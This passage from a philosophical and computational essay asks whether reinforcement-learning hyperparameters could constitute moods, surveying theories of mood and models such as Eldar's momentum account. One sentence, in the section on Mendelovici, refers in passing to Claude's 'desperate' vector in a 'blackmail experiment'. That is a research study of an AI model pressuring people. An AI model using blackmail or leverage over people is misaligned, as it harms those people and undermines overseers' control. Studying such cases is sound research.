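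But good news also lifts moods. Cassaghi discusses an example from the philosopher Kostochka, in which a depressed person goes back over her day, decides it went better than she had thought, and starts to feel better. Cassaghi replies that the new belief may set off the change automatically, much as people blush when they believe they have said something stupid. The reply is reasonable, since nobody thinks a blush is about anything. But it makes impenetrability harder to test in people, because an observer may be unable to tell whether a mood is responding sensibly to news or is merely triggered by it.

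### Energy and demand

Sizer's theory describes what a mood does to thinking, and Wong (2016), in *The mood-emotion loop*, adds an account of what moods respond to. He describes mood as a mechanism that monitors how much energy a person has compared with how much her surroundings seem to demand, and produces biases accordingly. A nurse who starts a second shift after four hours' sleep has less energy than she needs, so her mood drops, she narrows her attention to the most urgent tasks, and she becomes more cautious. The mechanism's purpose is to get her to do the right task with the right amount of effort.

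Wong keeps this mechanism separate from emotion but thinks the two affect each other. The biases of a low mood make someone more likely to judge a remark as hurtful. The resulting emotion has bodily effects, which change the energy that the mood mechanism monitors. Moods last longer than emotions, so Wong expects a mood to reinforce itself through emotions more often than an emotion reinforces itself through a mood. For example, depressed people easily become sad about one thing after another, but sadness about one thing doesn't always turn into depression.

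A robot could have such a mechanism. Suppose its battery is at 30% and its remaining deliveries need 50%, and a rule lowers γ and raises β so that it concentrates on the nearest deliveries by the routes it knows best. On Wong's account, this robot has a better claim to a mood than the agent whose settings shifted after losses, because the robot's settings track the balance of resources and demands. However, Wong grants that the subjective feeling of a mood may be essential to it, and that a functional theory may not capture that feeling. He falls back on a weaker claim, that mood necessarily *involves* the monitoring process. On that version, the process is necessary for having moods but may not be sufficient.

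Hatzimoysis (*In Search for the Rationality of Moods*, 2019) finds the monitoring account promising but thinks it gets some experiences badly wrong. He imagines a person for whom the world contains nothing worth pursuing. Her surroundings demand nothing of her, so however little energy she has, she has enough. The account seems to predict that she will be in an excellent mood, yet depressed people describe the world as empty of significance in just this way.

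One reply is that such a world demands a lot of her. It takes willpower to eat properly and see friends when nothing seems to matter, and she may not have enough. This is plausible for a person, but the reply needs a way to measure the demand that does not start from her low mood. Otherwise the theory can explain any low mood by supposing a hidden demand. We can measure the demand on the robot. If it is waiting in an empty building with a full battery and no deliveries to make, its situation demands almost nothing of it. The reply then does not apply, and the monitoring account implies that the robot should be in the best mood it can have.

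### Moods about everything

Many philosophers reject Sizer's starting point and hold that moods do have objects, though very large ones. Part of their motivation is representationalism, the view that how an experience feels depends entirely on what it represents. On this view, seeing a sunflower feels as it does because the experience represents something yellow. A mood that felt like something but represented nothing would refute the view. Fred Dretske, a leading defender, claimed that all mental facts are representational facts "plus or minus a bit". Kind (2013) reports in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods* that Dretske added the qualification because he did not know what to say about a general feeling of depression.

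Robert Solomon suggested in 1976 that euphoria and melancholy are about "the whole of our world", or about anything that comes our way. William Lyons and Tim Crane developed the first idea, holding that depression represents the whole world as pointless. Kenny is closer to the second, since he takes depression to be about the various things that seem black. Peter Goldie treats the difference between emotions and moods as a matter of degree. In his view, a mood is always about something, but something less specific than the object of an emotion.

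The shift in α, β and γ would not be a mood on any of these versions, because it does not represent the world as bad. A different change comes closer. Let the agent choose between two levers, worth 1.0 and 0.5, and resting, which is worth 0. One version of the agent keeps its values and lowers β from 5 to 2. Another keeps β at 5 and takes 1.0 off the value of both levers, as if everything it might do had become less worthwhile. The softmax rule gives these probabilities:

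| Choice | Originally | After β falls to 2 | After both levers lose 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lever | 92% | 67% | 48% |
| Worse lever | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| Rest | 0.6% | 9% | 48% |

The agent with the lower β keeps pulling levers but is less reliable at picking the better one. The agent that has lowered the levers' values rests about half the time, but when it does pull a lever, it picks the better one as reliably as before. The second pattern is much more like a depressed person's behavior. If the value of resting had also dropped by 1.0, the agent's behavior would not have changed, because softmax depends only on the differences between values.

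Uriah Kriegel's objection to these theories, which he calls the problem of shared contents, also applies to the marked-down agent. As Giustina explains in *Moods and the Salience of Subjectivity*, someone can believe that the world is pointless, or wonder whether it is, without feeling depressed. Similarly, if the agent values both levers less because the owner has cut their payouts, it is well informed rather than gloomy.

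In Kriegel's own theory, the pointlessness is part of the attitude rather than its content. Just as belief is a way of taking something to be true, depression is a way of relating to things in general that presents them as pointless without asserting that they are. This solves the problem of shared contents. A hyperparameter resembles such an attitude in that it affects how an agent deals with things rather than what it takes them to be like. But depression must also be directed at things in general, and affecting every choice among them does not make a β of 2 directed at them. Giustina objects that Kriegel still makes moods too outward-looking and too easy to separate from the rest of a person's experience.

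Kind objects that a mood can feel stronger while everything it represents stays the same. A father has been elated for hours since the birth of his daughter, and his elation deepens as he rocks her to sleep. Kind denies that the baby, or the whole world, must therefore seem more wonderful to him than a minute earlier. A representationalist could insist that the world does seem slightly better to him, but few people would report this unless the theory required it.

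The example of the father does not show that moods have no objects. Kind grants, for the sake of argument, that moods always have some very general content, and denies only that this content accounts for the feeling. A setting theory can at least describe his elation deepening without supposing that the baby looks any different. Settings come in degrees, so whatever bias makes up his elation could get stronger.

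Cassaghi bases another objection to the theories of general objects on how people explain what others do. "Benny ran out of the room because she was anxious" is a complete explanation, whereas "Benny ran out of the room because she believed" is not. But if her anxiety represents her whole environment as dangerous, that includes the corridor, and it is hard to see why she left the room. She might also believe that the corridor is safer, but then the explanation needs a second mental state that conflicts with the first.

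### A felt response to one's total environment

Jonathan Mitchell's theory is the most demanding of those that give moods an object. For Mitchell, a mood is a felt response to the light in which a person's total environment appears to her. That environment includes her surroundings and all her other relations to the world, including her values, her plans and what might still happen to her. When a man's relationship ends, his flat and his job may be unchanged, but he has lost the future he was working towards. His world looks bleak to him, and he responds with despair.

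Some survey evidence supports a view like this. Cassaghi repeats figures that Mitchell took from a 1969 study by Joel Davitz. In reports of depression, 42% of subjects mentioned that everything seemed useless, absurd or meaningless. In reports of cheerfulness, 66% mentioned that the world seemed basically good and beautiful. Cassaghi answers that many other people report moods that are about nothing, and that the two groups may be describing different states. The bleakness of the world may also be an effect of the mood rather than what the mood is about.

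Hatzimoysis thinks Mitchell asks too much of the person in the mood, since nobody can take in all their relations to the world at once. For example, a woman with a heavy cold may feel low even though her family is well and her work is going better than ever. Her mood would seem misplaced if it responded to her total environment, but most people would think the cold was reason enough to feel low.

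The agent with altered settings falls far short of Mitchell's conditions. An agent may learn a value for every situation it might enter, but it consults these values only one or two at a time. Even if a single internal state summarised them all, Mitchell would require the agent to respond to that summary with feeling. Changing α, β and γ together does not create such a summary or make the agent respond to one with feeling.

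### Scariness with nothing scary

In *Intentionalism about moods*, Mendelovici (2013) agrees with Sizer that some moods have no objects but thinks they still have content. She points out that being sad feels different from being sad about everything, which is hard to explain on the view that every mood is about the world. She thinks that view also makes moods too intellectual, because a creature would need an idea of the world as a whole before it could be anxious.

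Mendelovici's alternative starts from emotions. Fear of a dog represents the dog as scary, and anxiety represents the same scariness without attaching it to anything. Kind compares an emotion to a highlighted word and a mood to the highlighter ink by itself. Mendelovici concedes that colours do not work this way, since nobody sees blue without seeing something as blue. But thoughts can work in a similar way, since someone can have the idea of a cat without thinking that anything is a cat.

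Mendelovici cannot find these unattached properties simply by introspection, so she argues for them indirectly. The quality that people feel in anxiety also occurs in fear, where the experience represents something as having that quality. She concludes that the quality is a represented property in anxiety too.

Bordini (2017), in *Not in the Mood for Intentionalism*, replies that the argument relies on a biased sample. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who imagined researchers concluding that oak trees lose their leaves in winter after observing only oaks on the north side of a hill. Mendelovici likewise observed the quality only in emotions, then drew a conclusion about it wherever it occurs. In moods, Bordini says, the quality seems to belong to the experience itself rather than to anything the experience is of. His argument removes the support for Mendelovici's theory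 but doesn't refute it, because the qualities could be represented even if introspection gives no sign of it.

If Mendelovici is right, an anxious agent needs an internal state that represents danger without representing anything as dangerous. A γ of 0.7 is not such a state, though it may make the agent act as if it had little time left. Claude's "desperate" vector is a better candidate, because it had no object of its own in the blackmail experiment. But desperation is a feeling, not one of the properties Mendelovici means, such as scariness, which feelings present things as having.

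### Whether moods have a feeling of their own

Giustina thinks the dispute about objects has drawn attention away from an equally important feature of moods, which is that they make the subject's own experience salient. When she is elated, the chair and the cup look much as they always do, but she feels full of energy. When a light seems to get brighter, the light becomes more prominent in one's experience, whereas a deepening depression makes one's own state more prominent. Giustina concludes that any theory of mood must explain why this happens, and argues that neither the theories of general objects nor Mendelovici's theory does so.

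Giustina compares several alternatives without claiming to have settled the matter. The one she expects to defend treats a mood as an attitude towards one's whole current experience, so that depression presents all of it as dark and empty. A mood would then represent other mental states. She also considers whether a mood is a felt quality of one's experience as a whole rather than a representation. Either theory explains why a mood seems to colour everything, which Sizer explains by the wide use of a few operations. Giustina admits that it remains unclear what a moody attitude is.

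Another difficulty for Giustina's theory is that people sometimes learn of their moods from others. A man may be irritable all morning and notice only when a colleague asks what is wrong. Giustina could answer that she is describing the conscious experience of a mood, and that he was merely disposed to get angry until he noticed. But then her theory leaves out much of what people call moods. Her requirements are at least as hard for the agent to meet as Mitchell's, because shifting three settings doesn't give it experience or make it represent any experience it has.

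Cassaghi, by contrast, denies that moods feel like anything. The argument depends on representationalism, the view that a state must represent something to have a feeling. Cassaghi holds that moods represent nothing, so on this view they have no feeling. Cassaghi claims only that representationalists should accept this conclusion, and anyone who rejects representationalism can reject it.

The claim that elation doesn't feel like anything sounds absurd, so Cassaghi explains why people might think it does. An anxious person has many small fears and worries in the course of an hour. She is dimly aware of the tension they produce in her body but doesn't attend to what each one is about, so the tension seems to come from a single state that isn't about anything, which she calls her anxiety. When a noise in the next room catches her attention, one of the fears stands out and she is simply afraid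 of the noise.

Cassaghi suggests that a mood works like a knob that controls how many emotions of a certain kind a person has. On this view, the father in Kind's example is more deeply elated because he is having more moments of joy. Cassaghi even considers calling moods "purely functional parameters", which is very nearly what hyperparameters are.

Cassaghi's theory doesn't require a mood to have an object or a feeling, which removes two obstacles to attributing a mood to the agent. But it identifies a mood partly by the emotions it causes, so elation that did not make people happy about things would not be elation. A change in α, β and γ therefore counts as a mood only if it makes the agent have more emotions of some kind, and an agent without emotions can't meet this condition. Broekens's simulated walkers might meet it if their predictions of a fall amount to fear and some setting raises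 or lowers those predictions. In most learning agents, these settings are not connected to anything that resembles an emotion.

Other philosophers who deny that moods are about anything emphasize architecture less than Sizer does. Grzankowski and Textor (2022), in *Moods*, revive the older view that a mood is a disposition. To be irritable, for example, is to be ready to get annoyed, whatever the cause in the brain. A drop in β does dispose an agent to choose more erratically. But whether that disposition is a mood depends on what it is a disposition to do, and choosing erratically is not much like getting annoyed.

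### Does the agent have an architecture to bias?

Sizer's theory therefore remains the one that best supports attributing moods to the agent. But Sizer identifies moods with biases in human cognitive architecture, and she could take for granted that people have minds and moods. Her account of what moods consist in doesn't show which other things have them.

When engineers write an agent's program by hand, its operations and contents are easy to find. The learning rule and the softmax rule are operations, and the estimates Q(A) and Q(B) are contents. If we grant that Q(A) represents the reward from lever A, the agent has a very simple version of the two levels that Sizer distinguishes. A spreadsheet that forecasts next week's sales from past weeks has them too, but few people would accept that its smoothing factor puts it in a mood.

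We could exclude the spreadsheet by requiring the kinds of operation Sizer discusses, such as memory, attention and categorisation, but that would exclude the two-lever agent too. It stores only two numbers, not a large stock of memories in which a mood could favour the unhappy ones, and its attention cannot shift from one lever to the other. A more elaborate agent with the same change in α, β and γ might qualify, but only because it had a memory and attention for the settings to bias.

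Even in an agent that passes, it can be hard to tell a biased operation from changed content. The programmer of the earlier agent, which took 1.0 off the value of both levers, might have lowered the two stored estimates, or left them alone and made the agent subtract 1.0 whenever it reads one. The agent's choices will be the same at first. But lowering the estimates makes the agent represent the levers as worse, while subtracting at each reading gives it a bias in retrieval, which is what Sizer means by a mood. The distinction is harder to draw in trained neural networks, because the same weights store what a network has learned and determine how it processes new input.

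Pylyshyn's idea of impenetrability offers a practical way to tell an estimate from a bias. An experimenter can give the agent good evidence that the levers yield the same rewards as before. The loss of 1.0 is behaving like an estimate if it shrinks as the evidence comes in, and like a bias if it stays until something unrelated happens, such as a battery recharge.

When applied to the learning rate, however, the test is easier for crude adaptation to pass than for intelligent adaptation. One agent might follow a simple rule that raises α after large errors, whatever the errors were about. A more capable agent might read a notice saying that someone will rewire all the levers tonight, and raise α before making any errors because it understands what the notice means for its estimates. The second agent's learning rate then depends on its beliefs in the way that Pylyshyn's criterion excludes from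 the architecture. By Sizer's standard, the first agent's change of α may be a mood but the second's is not, although the second agent adapts its settings to its circumstances much better.

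## What do tested models of human mood say a mood is?

Sizer's theory might count a crude rule for raising α as a mood, but Sizer was not trying to predict how happy a particular person will be at a given moment. Some psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to do this by giving people small wins and losses, asking them every few trials how they feel, and fitting equations to the answers. In the leading models of this kind, mood is a quantity that the person keeps updating from recent experience, not a learning rate or an inverse temperature. In several of the models, mood also changes how good the next reward seems. Modellers call it a state variable, which *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder*, a review of such models, describes as a quantity that evolves over time and defines how the system behaves.

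### Happiness as a fading record of surprises

Robb Rutledge and colleagues published the best-known of these models in 2014. Their participants repeatedly chose between a certain sum of money and a gamble, and after every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, set out the equation:

Happiness at trial t = w₀ + w₁ Σ λ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ λ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ λ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

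The sums run over every trial j up to the present one. CR is the guaranteed amount, if the person took it. If she gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average payout and RPE is the reward prediction error relative to that average. The constant w₀ is her baseline happiness, and the other weights measure how much each term affects her happiness. The forgetting factor λ, which is unrelated to the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less. At λ = 0.7, a win five trials ago has 17% of the influence of a win just now.

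Suppose two people each win £2, one on a gamble worth £1 on average and the other on a gamble worth £1.80. The prediction error is £1 for the first and 20p for the second. Rutledge's team found that prediction errors had a larger weight in happiness than expected values did, so the person with the worse gamble should be happier. Happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on how much people had earned in total. The same pattern appeared in a smartphone version with 18,420 participants. In the brain scanner, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals, rose with prediction errors and with the happiness ratings that followed.

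This equation describes where happiness comes from but gives it nothing to do. An animal could learn just as well without it.

### Three fruit trees

Eldar and colleagues propose a use for it. When rain makes every tree in a valley bear more fruit, an animal that learns about each tree separately wastes time, because a surprise at one tree is evidence about the others. Keeping a running average of recent surprises is a cheap way to use that evidence. If a single learning rate η serves for both updates (the paper allows two), the rules are:

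m ← m + η[(r − v) − m]

v ← v + η(f m + r − v)

Here r is the fruit the animal finds, v is its estimate for that tree, and r − v is the prediction error. The mood m is a moving average of these errors across all the trees. The animal learns as if it had found f m more fruit than it did, where the scaling factor f sets the strength of mood's effect.

Suppose an animal visits three trees that each yield a reward of 1. Its estimate for each tree starts at v = 0, its mood starts at a neutral m = 0, and η = 0.2 and f = 0.5. At the first tree, mood adds nothing, so the estimate rises to 0.200, and the surprise raises m to 0.2. At the second, the animal learns as if the reward were 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1, so the estimate rises to 0.220 and m rises to 0.36. At the third, it learns as if the reward were 1.18, so the estimate rises to 0.236. Without mood, all three estimates would be 0.200.

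If the trees keep yielding 1, the estimates catch up, the surprises stop and m returns to zero. Mood therefore follows changes in reward rather than its level, which is why Eldar and colleagues call it momentum. The equation for m has the same form as the momentum term in some algorithms that train neural networks.

One might think that a good mood is just a faster learning rate under another name. For the third tree there is no difference, because an α of 0.236 and no mood at all would also have given an estimate of 0.236. Other outcomes separate them:

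| What the animal finds | Neutral mood, α = 0.2 | Good mood (f m = 0.18), α = 0.2 | Neutral mood, α = 0.236 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree valued at 0 yields 1 | 0.200 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Tree valued at 0.5 yields 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| Tree valued at 0.5 yields nothing | 0.400 | 0.436 | 0.382 |

When an animal finds a tree empty, a good mood makes it lower its estimate of that tree less, whereas a higher α makes it lower the estimate more. A good mood even raises the estimate of a tree that yielded exactly what the animal expected. The equations do not include the inverse temperature β, because they describe how the animal learns and don't specify how it chooses.

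The model does have settings, η and f. *Parameters as Trait Indicators*, which applies such models to emotional intelligence, treats f as a lasting difference between people in how stable their moods are. A high f creates a feedback loop in which good moods make outcomes seem better, which produces more good surprises. Expectations then become too high, and disappointment follows. With η at 0.2 and a single tree that always yields 1, these swings die out if f is below 9 and grow without limit if f is above 9. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such a loop contributes to bipolar disorder, in which mood can swing even when nothing outside has changed.

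In the present model (with f at zero, for simplicity), the earlier agent that learned faster from bad surprises than from good ones would be in a good mood, even though it undervalued its levers in a way that looked like gloom. Its estimate for the fifty-fifty lever hovers around 0.2, so each win beats the estimate by 0.8, each loss falls short by 0.2, and the average surprise is +0.3. With the two rates swapped, the estimate hovers around 0.8, the average surprise is −0.3, and mood stays low. Eldar and colleagues suggest that learning too little from bad surprises may lead to depression. They also speculate that most people are fairly cheerful and cautious because they learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones. If so, unequal learning rates are a cause of mood, and someone who expects little may be in good spirits.

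### The wheel of fortune

The equations imply that people overvalue whatever they learn about while happy. Eldar and Niv tested this in a 2015 experiment, which Eldar and colleagues summarise. Participants learned by trial and error which of several slot machines paid best. They then won or lost $7 in a wheel-of-fortune draw, learned about a new set of machines with similar odds, and finally chose between machines from the two sets. Among people who reported high emotional instability, those who had won preferred the machines they learned about after the draw, and those who had lost preferred the earlier ones. The draw also changed their reported mood and the striatum's response to later rewards.

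The mood and choice results come from 28 people per group and the imaging results from only 13, so the brain finding needs more caution. The restriction to emotionally unstable people makes sense if f varies from person to person, but it also makes the experiment weak evidence about everyone else.

A lower β after a loss would have made people's choices more random during the second game, but it is hard to see why it would make them prefer those machines less afterwards. A change in α is a more plausible explanation for the preferences, because if people start from low estimates and run out of time to learn, a faster learner ends up with higher estimates. However, Eldar and colleagues cite separate evidence that rewards have less effect on the later choices of people in a depressed mood, and that a lower valuation of reward explains this better than slower learning does.

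Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020), in *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, added a drug to the design. For a week, 64 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or citalopram, an SSRI antidepressant that acts on serotonin, every day. They learned which images tended to earn them 3p, and on two of the days they played a wheel of fortune between learning blocks. Each person had one win and one loss of £7 to £9. Across the two groups, people preferred images they had learned about in a better mood. Citalopram strengthened this preference after a win and made no detectable difference after a loss.

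In the model that best fitted the volunteers' choices, mood raised or lowered the subjective value of each reward, and citalopram increased the effect of good moods. The learning rate and the randomness of choice did not differ between the drug and placebo groups. The volunteers on citalopram were no happier before the draw than those on placebo, and the draw changed their mood no more.

The drug thus seems to have altered something like f while leaving m where it was. This is awkward for the view that moods are settings, because a drug that acts on a neuromodulator changed a setting that governs learning without immediately changing anyone's mood. The volunteers' next piece of luck did have a larger effect on what they learned. Michely and colleagues suggest that such a loop could explain why antidepressants take weeks to work. They did find a difference in mood later in the session, but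 it was not significantly larger than the immediate difference, and they advise caution about it.

### Do moods change α or β?

The citalopram study compared a drug with a placebo, so it cannot rule out that good and bad moods themselves shift the learning rate. A direct test requires putting people into different moods and measuring the settings.

In *What is in the feedback?*, Bakic, De Raedt and colleagues (2015) had 45 students each relive a happy, neutral or sad memory repeatedly during a session of about two hours. In between, the students learned which of two keys went with each of six pictures. For some pictures the same key was always correct, for others it was correct 80% of the time, and for the rest the feedback was random. The memories affected mood as intended. Happiness ratings started at about 45 in all three groups, and at the last comparison they averaged 68 in the happy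 group, 48 in the neutral group and 18 in the sad group.

Yet the groups did not differ significantly in learning rate or in how randomly they chose. After 240 trials of each block, informative feedback stopped, so the students had to rely on what they already knew. A lower β should have reduced accuracy in the remaining trials, where new learning could not mask its effect, but the three groups were about equally accurate.

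With 14 students in the happy group, 14 in the neutral group and 17 in the sad group, only a large effect had a good chance of showing up. The same team had earlier found that a happy mood raised the learning rate but did not change exploration. Bakic and colleagues noticed that the happy participants in the earlier study were also more aroused than the neutral ones, while those in the later study were not reliably so. Arousal may therefore be needed to speed up learning. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. If it is right, α may depend partly on arousal, whereas Eldar's m covers only the valence of mood.

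Later evidence is mixed. An exploratory analysis in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* compared people's day-to-day mood with their fitted learning rates. In a task with several options, happiness was, if anything, associated with a lower learning rate for losses, and stress with a higher one. In another task, where the better option switched from time to time, there was no sign of a relationship.

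Mood as Eldar describes it would also produce the result for losses, even though that result looks like mood adjusting α. Suppose a lever's estimated payout is 0.5, the learning rate η is 0.2 and a good mood adds 0.18 to every reward. A payout of 1 then raises the estimate by 0.136 instead of 0.1, and a payout of 0 lowers it by 0.064 instead of 0.1. A researcher whose model left out mood would infer a learning rate of 0.272 for gains and 0.128 for losses, although η never changed. The earlier finding by Bakic and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because larger increases in happiness went with faster learning from both positive and negative feedback.

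In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, two further samples watched a wheel of fortune. The draw changed their mood but had no significant effect on how often they picked the shape with the better odds (p = 0.136 and p = 0.123). We would expect this if mood raises the estimates of all the shapes by about the same amount. A large change in β should have changed how often they picked the better shape.

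As for β, *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* links greater day-to-day variation in people's moods to more random choices. This correlation doesn't establish that a low mood made anyone choose more randomly, and being prone to mood swings is not itself a mood.

*Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence that mood directly affects choice. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, and the experimenters rigged the difficulty and feedback to create good and bad spells. Between questions, participants decided whether to accept a challenge to squeeze a handgrip with just the right force, for varying stakes. They got no feedback on their grip, so learning could not explain their choices. In the second experiment,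 people in a better mood accepted more challenges than expected from the odds and stakes alone.

In the brain-imaging experiment, where mood was inferred from the run of quiz feedback, better mood went with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and less in the anterior insula. More activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex went with more weight on the possible gain, and more activity in the insula with more weight on the possible loss. These weights are settings because they govern how people choose, so mood probably does adjust some settings. But β would scale the influence of gains and losses together, whereas mood changes their relative weight. In this account, too, mood is separate from the settings it changes.

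### What the variable keeps track of

The models agree better on the kind of thing a mood is than on what it records. In Eldar's equations, a spell of good weather improves an animal's mood even though the animal did nothing to bring it about. Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2021), in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, tie mood to the agent's own actions. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would get on average from the same situation, given how it usually chooses:

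A = Q(action) − V(situation)

The valence of mood is then a running total of recent advantages, in which older ones count for less and less. Suppose a woman opens one of two boxes at random, expecting about £3, and finds £5. She then learns that the other box held £20. Her reward prediction error is +£2, so m rises in Eldar's model. But a random choice between those boxes is worth £12.50 on average, so the advantage of her choice was −£7.50. Her mood therefore falls in Bennett and colleagues' model, which fits the annoyance most people would expect her to feel.

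*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) varied the size and probability of rewards independently. It found that happiness followed people's errors about probability, which they needed for learning, and not the part of the reward that was irrelevant to learning. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren, Zheng and colleagues) found that early events affect reported mood more strongly than recent ones, which is hard to reconcile with a forgetting factor that favours the latest trial. In *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, different models fitted different groups of adolescents best. The best-fitting model for the suicidal patients averaged recent rewards, without using prediction errors, and explained on average 42% of the variation in mood ratings.

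Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, tested how well researchers can measure the quantities in these models. They simulated people's mood ratings using known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters from the ratings. At realistic levels of noise, they recovered the weights, including the weight of feedback on mood, fairly well, with correlations above 0.67 between true and recovered values. They recovered the effect of mood on how people perceive feedback, their counterpart of f, poorly, with correlations below 0.40. When the simulated people rated their mood on fewer trials, the analysis tended to select a simpler model without this effect, even when the simulation had included it.

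They also had 163 volunteers do the tasks twice, two weeks apart. Baseline mood and the weight of accumulated feedback were satisfactorily stable between sessions. So there is good reason to trust that recent outcomes change people's mood roughly as these models describe. The evidence that mood then affects how people perceive the next outcome is weaker, at least when it comes from mood ratings. The wheel-of-fortune experiments test for that effect in people's choices instead, and Michely and colleagues report that they could recover their own parameters accurately in simulations. The case for f therefore depends mainly on a few choice experiments with modest samples.

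Carrillo and colleagues also mention a model of their own in which mood tracks the average reward available, minus the effort and time needed to get it, rather than whether rewards are improving. Under this model, unlike Eldar's, a comfortable life with no surprises could sustain a good mood.

### Could a state variable still be a setting?

If these models are broadly right, the agent whose α, β and γ shifted after a run of losses doesn't have a mood in their sense, because it has no variable that tracks how well things have been going. If it had such a variable, m, the losses might well have lowered it, but the same drop could have occurred with α, β and γ unchanged. Conversely, citalopram apparently changed a setting without changing mood.

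The animal learns m, which moves a fraction η towards each new surprise, just as v moves towards each new reward. This estimate can be mistaken. Eldar and colleagues point out that a mood may reflect momentum when the environment has none, as when a gambler's lucky streak makes every table in the casino look promising. A hyperparameter, by contrast, is distinct from what the system has learned. Someone who identifies moods with settings could reasonably reply that m is a setting too, because it changes with circumstances and affects every estimate the animal updates, so it seems to meet the definition of a context-adapted hyperparameter. But even if m is both an estimate and a setting, it resembles a mood because it is an estimate.

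That would conflict with Sizer's view that moods don't represent anything. It fits somewhat better with the view of philosophers who say moods have a general object, although "rewards around here are improving" is a much narrower object than the whole world.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to moods outside the laboratory. The experiments last minutes or hours, mostly involve small sums of money, and measure mood on a scale from unhappy to happy. Irritability and anxiety don't fit easily on that scale, and Eldar and colleagues leave open whether an anxious mood is momentum in bad outcomes. Erdman and Eldar, in *The computational psychopathology of emotion*, propose that moods may be sums of successive emotions, so that there are as many kinds of mood as of emotion. Emotions would then produce moods, which reverses the direction of influence in Cassaghi's knob account.

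*On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (Trimmer, Paul and colleagues, 2013) gives mood two dimensions, expectation and preparedness, and shows that they are enough to decide optimally whether to approach or withdraw from something that may be a benefit or a threat. Expectation resembles m. Preparedness seems more like a setting, and may be the closest thing in this literature to what Doya and Gros had in mind.

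A learning rate that rises with the size of recent errors would carry information about how unpredictable the world has become. Some theorists think moods are expectations about this unpredictability, so a defender of settings could also point to such a learning rate. But it would rise as much after a run of windfalls as after a run of disasters, whereas m would be positive after the windfalls and negative after the disasters.

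## Can a parameter setting represent the state of the world?

A learning rate α that rises when the world becomes less predictable carries information about the world, even if it isn't about any particular lever. An engineer who saw only the α of a well-designed agent could guess whether its surroundings had been changing lately. But carrying information isn't enough for representation, since the engineer could also tell from a puddle that it had rained, and a puddle doesn't represent rain. Whether α represents changeability or only varies with it depends on how the connection works and why it exists.

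### Learning faster in a changing world

Suppose blue is the correct answer 80% of the time and then, without warning, only 20% of the time. An agent with an α of 0.05 will typically need about 14 trials before its estimate falls below one half, while an agent with an α of 0.25 will need about three. But when the odds are stable, the faster agent's estimate is typically off by about 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for the slower one. A good learner should therefore have a high α when the odds change often and a low α when they don't.

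*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people make this adjustment. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, each showing the points they would win if that colour was correct. The points varied at random, so only the chance of each colour was worth learning. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched every 30 or 40 trials between 80% blue and 80% green. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. In both groups, the learning rates that best fitted people's choices were higher in the volatile phase.

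Behrens and colleagues compared these people with an ideal learner, a program that estimates the chance of blue, how fast that chance is changing (the volatility) and how far the volatility itself is likely to change. The program has no separate setting for α. Surprising outcomes raise its estimate of volatility, which makes its estimate of the chance of blue less certain, so the next outcome changes that estimate more. Behrens and colleagues report that the program predicted 87% of people's choices. A model with one fixed α per person (18 learning rates) predicted 85%, and a model with a separate α for each phase (36 learning rates) predicted 86%. These margins are small, but the program had no learning rates tuned to the participants, as the other models did.

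Eighteen people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner. When they saw an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the estimated volatility. People who showed a larger effect also had higher learning rates on average. This correlation is limited evidence because it concerns each person's average learning rate rather than how much they adjusted it, and the difference in learning rate between the phases was only a trend in the scanner. Behrens and colleagues add that the region may use the estimate of volatility without computing or storing it.

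A high α is also ambiguous. An agent in a new environment should learn fast even if nothing there ever changes, because it has little experience of it. A high α therefore indicates, at best, that the agent's estimates are unreliable, which may be because the world is changing or because the agent doesn't yet know it well.

### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, propose that the brain uses acetylcholine to signal expected uncertainty and noradrenaline to signal unexpected uncertainty. Someone who watches the weather forecast every evening knows roughly how often it is wrong, which is expected uncertainty. If the forecasts suddenly become much worse, the viewer faces unexpected uncertainty and might do better to look at the clouds instead.

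One wrong forecast doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the viewer faces, so the two signals have to work together. In the task that Yu and Dayan modelled, several coloured arrows appear, and arrows of one colour usually point to where a light will come on. The experimenter sometimes changes the relevant colour without warning. Let ACh be the estimated chance that the relevant arrow misleads on any one trial, and NA the estimated chance that the learner is following the wrong colour. The learner should conclude that the colour has changed when

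NA > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If the arrow misleads only 1% of the time, the threshold is 2%, and a single failure may be enough to cross it. If it misleads 30% of the time, the threshold is 37.5%, and the learner should tolerate several failures before inferring a change. In the simulations, noradrenaline occasionally signalled a change that had not happened, mostly when the arrow was unreliable. Yu and Dayan call this a false alarm, a term that would not apply to a puddle because a puddle cannot misrepresent anything.

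Yu and Dayan also cite animal experiments in which rats given idazoxan, a drug that boosts noradrenaline, adapted faster when the cues marking the right route through a maze changed from spatial to visual. The drug made the rats readier to treat the maze as changed, which would be a handicap if the maze had stayed the same. As Yu and Dayan point out, it did not make them better learners in general.

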